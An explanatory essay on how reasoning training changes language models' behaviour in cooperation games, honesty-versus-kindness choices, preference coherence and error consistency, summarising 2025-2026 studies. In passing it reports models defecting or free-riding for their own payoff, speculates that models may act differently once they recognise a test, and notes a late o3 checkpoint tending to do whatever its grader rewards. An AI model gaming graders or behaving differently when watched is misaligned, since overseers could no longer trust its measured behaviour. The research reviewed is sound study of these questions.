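The chat models contributed more than the reasoning models and never free-rode by this definition. However, all the reasoning models came from OpenAI and none is known to share a base model with any of the chat models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning training. The o3-mini rows show one model at different levels of reasoning effort, and its average contribution rose with effort. That trend is weak evidence, because the researchers could afford only one run at high effort.

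### What still holds in newer models

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) compared three older chat models with three newer reasoning models from the same companies. The models played 20 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma against a scripted partner. Each player earns 5 points if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 7 and the cooperator 2.

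The newer models cooperated in 52% to 57% of rounds, within the older models' range of 43% to 57%. The collapse in cooperation from GPT-4o to o1 did not reappear, but the games differ. Li and Shirado's models played the Prisoner's Dilemma only once, whereas these games were repeated, and a player who will meet the same partner again can profit from cooperating. The newer models cooperated 91% of the time with a generous partner and 18% of the time with an extortionate one, which is sensible in a repeated game.

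The same models then played a harmony game, where cooperating scores higher than defecting whatever the partner does. Cooperating earns 8 points if the partner cooperates and 7 if the partner defects, while defecting earns 7 and 3 respectively. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they copied the partner's last move. The newer ones always cooperated. They still did when the researchers set their reasoning effort to the minimum, except for one defection by Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the improvement may partly come from training. But reasoning training isn't enough by itself, since none of six open models always cooperated, including two that their developers label as thinking models.

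In the last round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can defect without retaliation. The table shows how often each model cooperated with a generous partner in that round, calculated from the published counts.

| Company | Older chat model | Newer reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 100% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 100% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 73% | Gemini 3: 61% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 72% | GPT-5.2: 0% |

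People in an earlier experiment with the same design cooperated in 52% of cases. Reasoning training doesn't seem to push every model toward selfish play, since Claude didn't change. As de Melo and colleagues point out, the model generations also differ in data, size and safety training, so the table can't show why GPT-5.2 defects.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) contradicts one of the 2025 results. It uses a wider set of games, including several versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, and finds that R1 cooperates more than V3. It also finds that Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates almost equally with and without reasoning. Whether a chat model or its reasoning counterpart cooperates more can therefore depend on the choice of games and prompts.

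The amount of history a model is given can also affect how often it cooperates. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout always cooperated in a public goods game when it had no history, but only about 70% of the time with the longest history. Llama 3.3 70B almost always cooperated at every history length. *Coopshift* (2026) concludes that post-training amplifies this kind of decline in cooperation.

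*Coopshift* includes a case study of one 8-billion-parameter model at seven checkpoints: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the model after each of five stages of reinforcement learning, on human preferences, instruction-following, mathematics, code and software repair. This design can separate the effect of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards from that of SFT, which the general conclusion about post-training does not do.

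### Selfishness or better play

Li and Shirado's prompts describe the payoffs and say that the preferable strategy is uncertain, but they don't tell the models to earn as many points as possible, so each model has to infer the goal. A player who treats the one-round game as a puzzle with a correct answer will keep the points, since keeping always earns more. Reinforcement learning on problems with correct answers might encourage models to treat the game this way. Li and Shirado instead suggest that reasoning techniques carry over a competitive outlook from programs built to win at poker. This seems less likely for a model such as R1, which learned to reason mainly on tasks without an opponent.

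The Dictator Game helps to separate the two explanations because it involves no strategy. A player who cared only about points would give nothing, but the four reasoning models gave away 28% to 42% on average, and o1 gave nothing in only 16% of trials. In the Ultimatum Game, rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing, so a player who cared only about points would accept any offer above zero. R1's minimum acceptable offer averaged 22 points out of 100, compared with 10 for V3.

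The evidence on punishment is mixed too. Li and Shirado let each model give up 6 points to take 30 away from a player who had robbed someone else. GPT-4o did this 98% of the time and o1 only 59%, which is consistent with o1 saving its points. But R1 punished the robber every time, slightly more often than V3.

A generous player and a selfish one would both cooperate in the harmony game, so the newer models' perfect scores show that they understood the payoffs, but not whether they were generous or selfish. The older models' mistakes suggest that some of their cooperation in other games was a habit of copying the partner, which is weak evidence of good values.

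In some cases, models' explanations suggest that they defect out of selfishness. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues quote o1-mini explaining that it free-rides because contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". Groups that defected more over time cited game theory's standard solution much more often than groups that cooperated. But a model could give the same explanation if it treated the game as a test and supplied the textbook answer. The distinction matters to the other players only if the model behaves differently when it recognizes that the stakes are real, and none of these experiments tests that.

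Neither kind of model matches human play well. Li and Shirado took their title from work by David Rand and colleagues, who found that people who decided quickly contributed more than people who took their time, though researchers still dispute the explanation. If that finding is right, a model that becomes less generous as it reasons is changing in the same direction as people do. In the experiment that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted, people contributed 18.3 tokens out of 20, close to Llama's 18.7. But people punished more often than they rewarded, while every model preferred rewards, Llama by a very wide margin. In the last round of the game that de Melo and colleagues used, people were split almost evenly between cooperating and defecting, so Claude, which always cooperated, matches them about as poorly as GPT-5.2, which always defected, though most people would still rather have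 Claude as a partner.

### Honesty against kindness

Games with points invite players to win. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, studied a choice without points, in which a speaker has to comment on something like a friend's bad cake. The speaker can call it "terrible", for example, or soften the verdict to "not amazing". The researchers adapted a psychological model that gives each remark a total value:

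value = *w*₁ × information + *w*₂ × kindness + *w*₃ × impression

Information is how well the friend could work out the speaker's real opinion. Kindness is how good that opinion would seem to the friend. Impression is how clearly the remark shows the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The team estimated the weights that best explained each language model's choices.

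Reasoning versions of the models gave more weight to information relative to kindness, and a small amount of reasoning was enough to produce the change. This looks like a preference for accuracy over tact, which could count as greater honesty. It can't be greed, because the models had nothing to gain. Only the Claude comparison used the same model with and without reasoning. For the other two companies, the reasoning versions were different models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini in place of GPT-4o.

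Murthy and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 on two sets of human or synthetic preferences using two methods, including reinforcement learning against a reward model. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. The choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the preference data or the method, as we would expect if values are fixed early. However, the team started from chat models, so the difference between them could come from the companies' post-training as well as from pretraining.

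### Testing preferences by changing the stakes

Counting cooperative choices doesn't show whether they belong to a stable set of preferences. An earlier study by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and concluded that preferences become more coherent as models grow. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) gave models a harder test, in which a model that prefers one outcome to another should still prefer it after that outcome is improved.

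1. The researchers take an outcome and have a language model write three worse versions and three better ones. A ladder might run from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one.
2. The tested model compares each of the seven versions with 30 fixed outcomes, 20 times each. Half of the trials reverse the order of the options.
3. For each fixed outcome, the researchers list how often the model chose each version, from worst to best. The list passes if the rate never falls.

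Choice rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% pass. If the fifth rate were 48%, the list would fail, because the model would choose a better version less often than a worse one. With 100 ladders, each model produces 3,000 lists, and its coherence score is the share of those lists that pass. The test is strict, and seven different rates in random order would pass, on average, only once in 5,040 tries.

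| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | +32.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | +20.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | +17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | +4.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | +2.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | −8.8 |

When the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one more than 90% of the time, so the failures don't come from confusion about which version is better.

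Coherence did not rise steadily with size. Mini, the middle model of the GPT-5.4 family, scored highest both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than the full GPT-5.4 scored with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation might make small models more coherent than their teachers, but they could not test this.

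Reasoning mode made a larger difference than size in the GPT-5.4 family, where Nano with reasoning scored higher than the full model without it. Across the other three models, the average change was only about −1 point. The gain also varied by subject. For Mini, reasoning raised coherence from 58% to 86% on global politics but only from 29% to 36% on personal freedom. These figures are rough because there were only seven ladders for global politics and three for personal freedom.

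The coherence score may exaggerate the benefit of reasoning. A list also passes if the rate never changes, so a model that ignores the differences between versions can score well. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest score in the table, but its average choice rates hardly rose from the worst version to the best. When Ajayi and colleagues turned reasoning on in Mini, the coherence score rose, but the share of lists with a statistically reliable trend fell from 82% to 70%. Some of the gain may therefore come from firmer choices that depend less on the stakes. Such choices can be reasonable, since someone who prefers world peace to any generator should never change their answer.

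### Different wordings of the same question

A simpler kind of consistency is giving the same answer when only the wording changes. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, each with reasoning on and off. It counted a mismatch when the result for the original question, such as correct or incorrect, differed from the most common result across its rewordings. On average, larger models had fewer mismatches, and so did models with reasoning on.

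In the study's main results, the mismatch rate on grade-school mathematics fell from 17.7% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 4.1% for the largest. But on a test of obscure facts, the rate was 9.1% for the smallest model and 15.0% for the largest. The smallest model got every original question on that test wrong, so its lower mismatch rate mostly reflects consistent failure.

These questions have right answers, and a model that learns the answer will usually give it however someone words the question. Reasoning can help the model reach the same answer from different wordings. A choice between loyalty and fairness may have no right answer, so the result supports Ajayi and colleagues only indirectly.

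### Why longer reasoning can go with less consistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found something that at first seems to contradict the benefit of reasoning. The longer models reasoned, the less consistent their errors were. The team wanted to know whether advanced AI would fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically, so they split error into two parts:

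error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the correct one. Variance is how much its answers differ from their own average. Suppose the correct answer is 100 and a model answers twice:

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 and 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 90 and 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 100 and 120 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |

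The first model is consistently wrong, while the second is right on average but wrong each time. Hägele and colleagues call the last column error-incoherence. For multiple-choice questions, they used a probability-based version of the formula and usually sampled at least 30 answers per question.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, on questions about science and AI safety. It also rose with the number of actions the models took in coding tasks. This is partly because models reason longer about harder questions. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The answers with more reasoning were still much less consistent, although about equally accurate.

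This doesn't show that more reasoning causes inconsistency. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. A long chain of thought may instead result from inconsistency, since a model that keeps switching between answers will write more. If so, the result is compatible with the other two studies, because reasoning could make answers steadier overall even though the longest attempts are the least steady.

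As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall and the model becomes steadier. For example, if bias² falls from 60 to 10 and variance falls from 40 to 20, the variance share rises from 40% to 67%.

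Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a stable bad goal. Their evidence comes mostly from tasks where the training goal and the correct answer agree. They warn that a badly chosen reward would add to bias, which could then dominate as models improve. A model that reliably does what its grader rewards, as the late o3 checkpoint tended to, would make consistent errors whenever the grader was wrong.

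### What consistency can't show about drift

Turning reasoning on doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because both modes use the same trained parameters. Nano's gain of 33 points could mean that reasoning makes its preferences more coherent, or that training had left its direct answers unusually erratic. The study by Ajayi and colleagues also changed the prompt, telling the model to take its time when reasoning was on. To measure the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would have to run the ladders on checkpoints from before and after RLVR, in both modes.

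GLM-4.5 Base, the one base model in that study, had a coherence score of 10.1%, compared with 79.5% for the finished GLM-4.5 without reasoning. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the researchers read the base model's probabilities instead of collecting its answers, and small fluctuations in a probability are enough to fail the test. The base model did respond to the stakes, with a reliable trend in 87% of its lists, compared with 79% for the finished model.

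A rise in coherence after pretraining would not necessarily mean that a model had become more or less human. People are inconsistent too, and Ajayi and colleagues did not test people on their ladders, so nobody knows what score would be typical for a person. They found low coherence on religion and personal freedom, and suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in their training text. A base model imitates millions of writers, so it could contradict itself even if each writer were perfectly consistent. Training it to act as one character might make it more coherent, and so more like an individual person, but worse at representing the range of human opinion.
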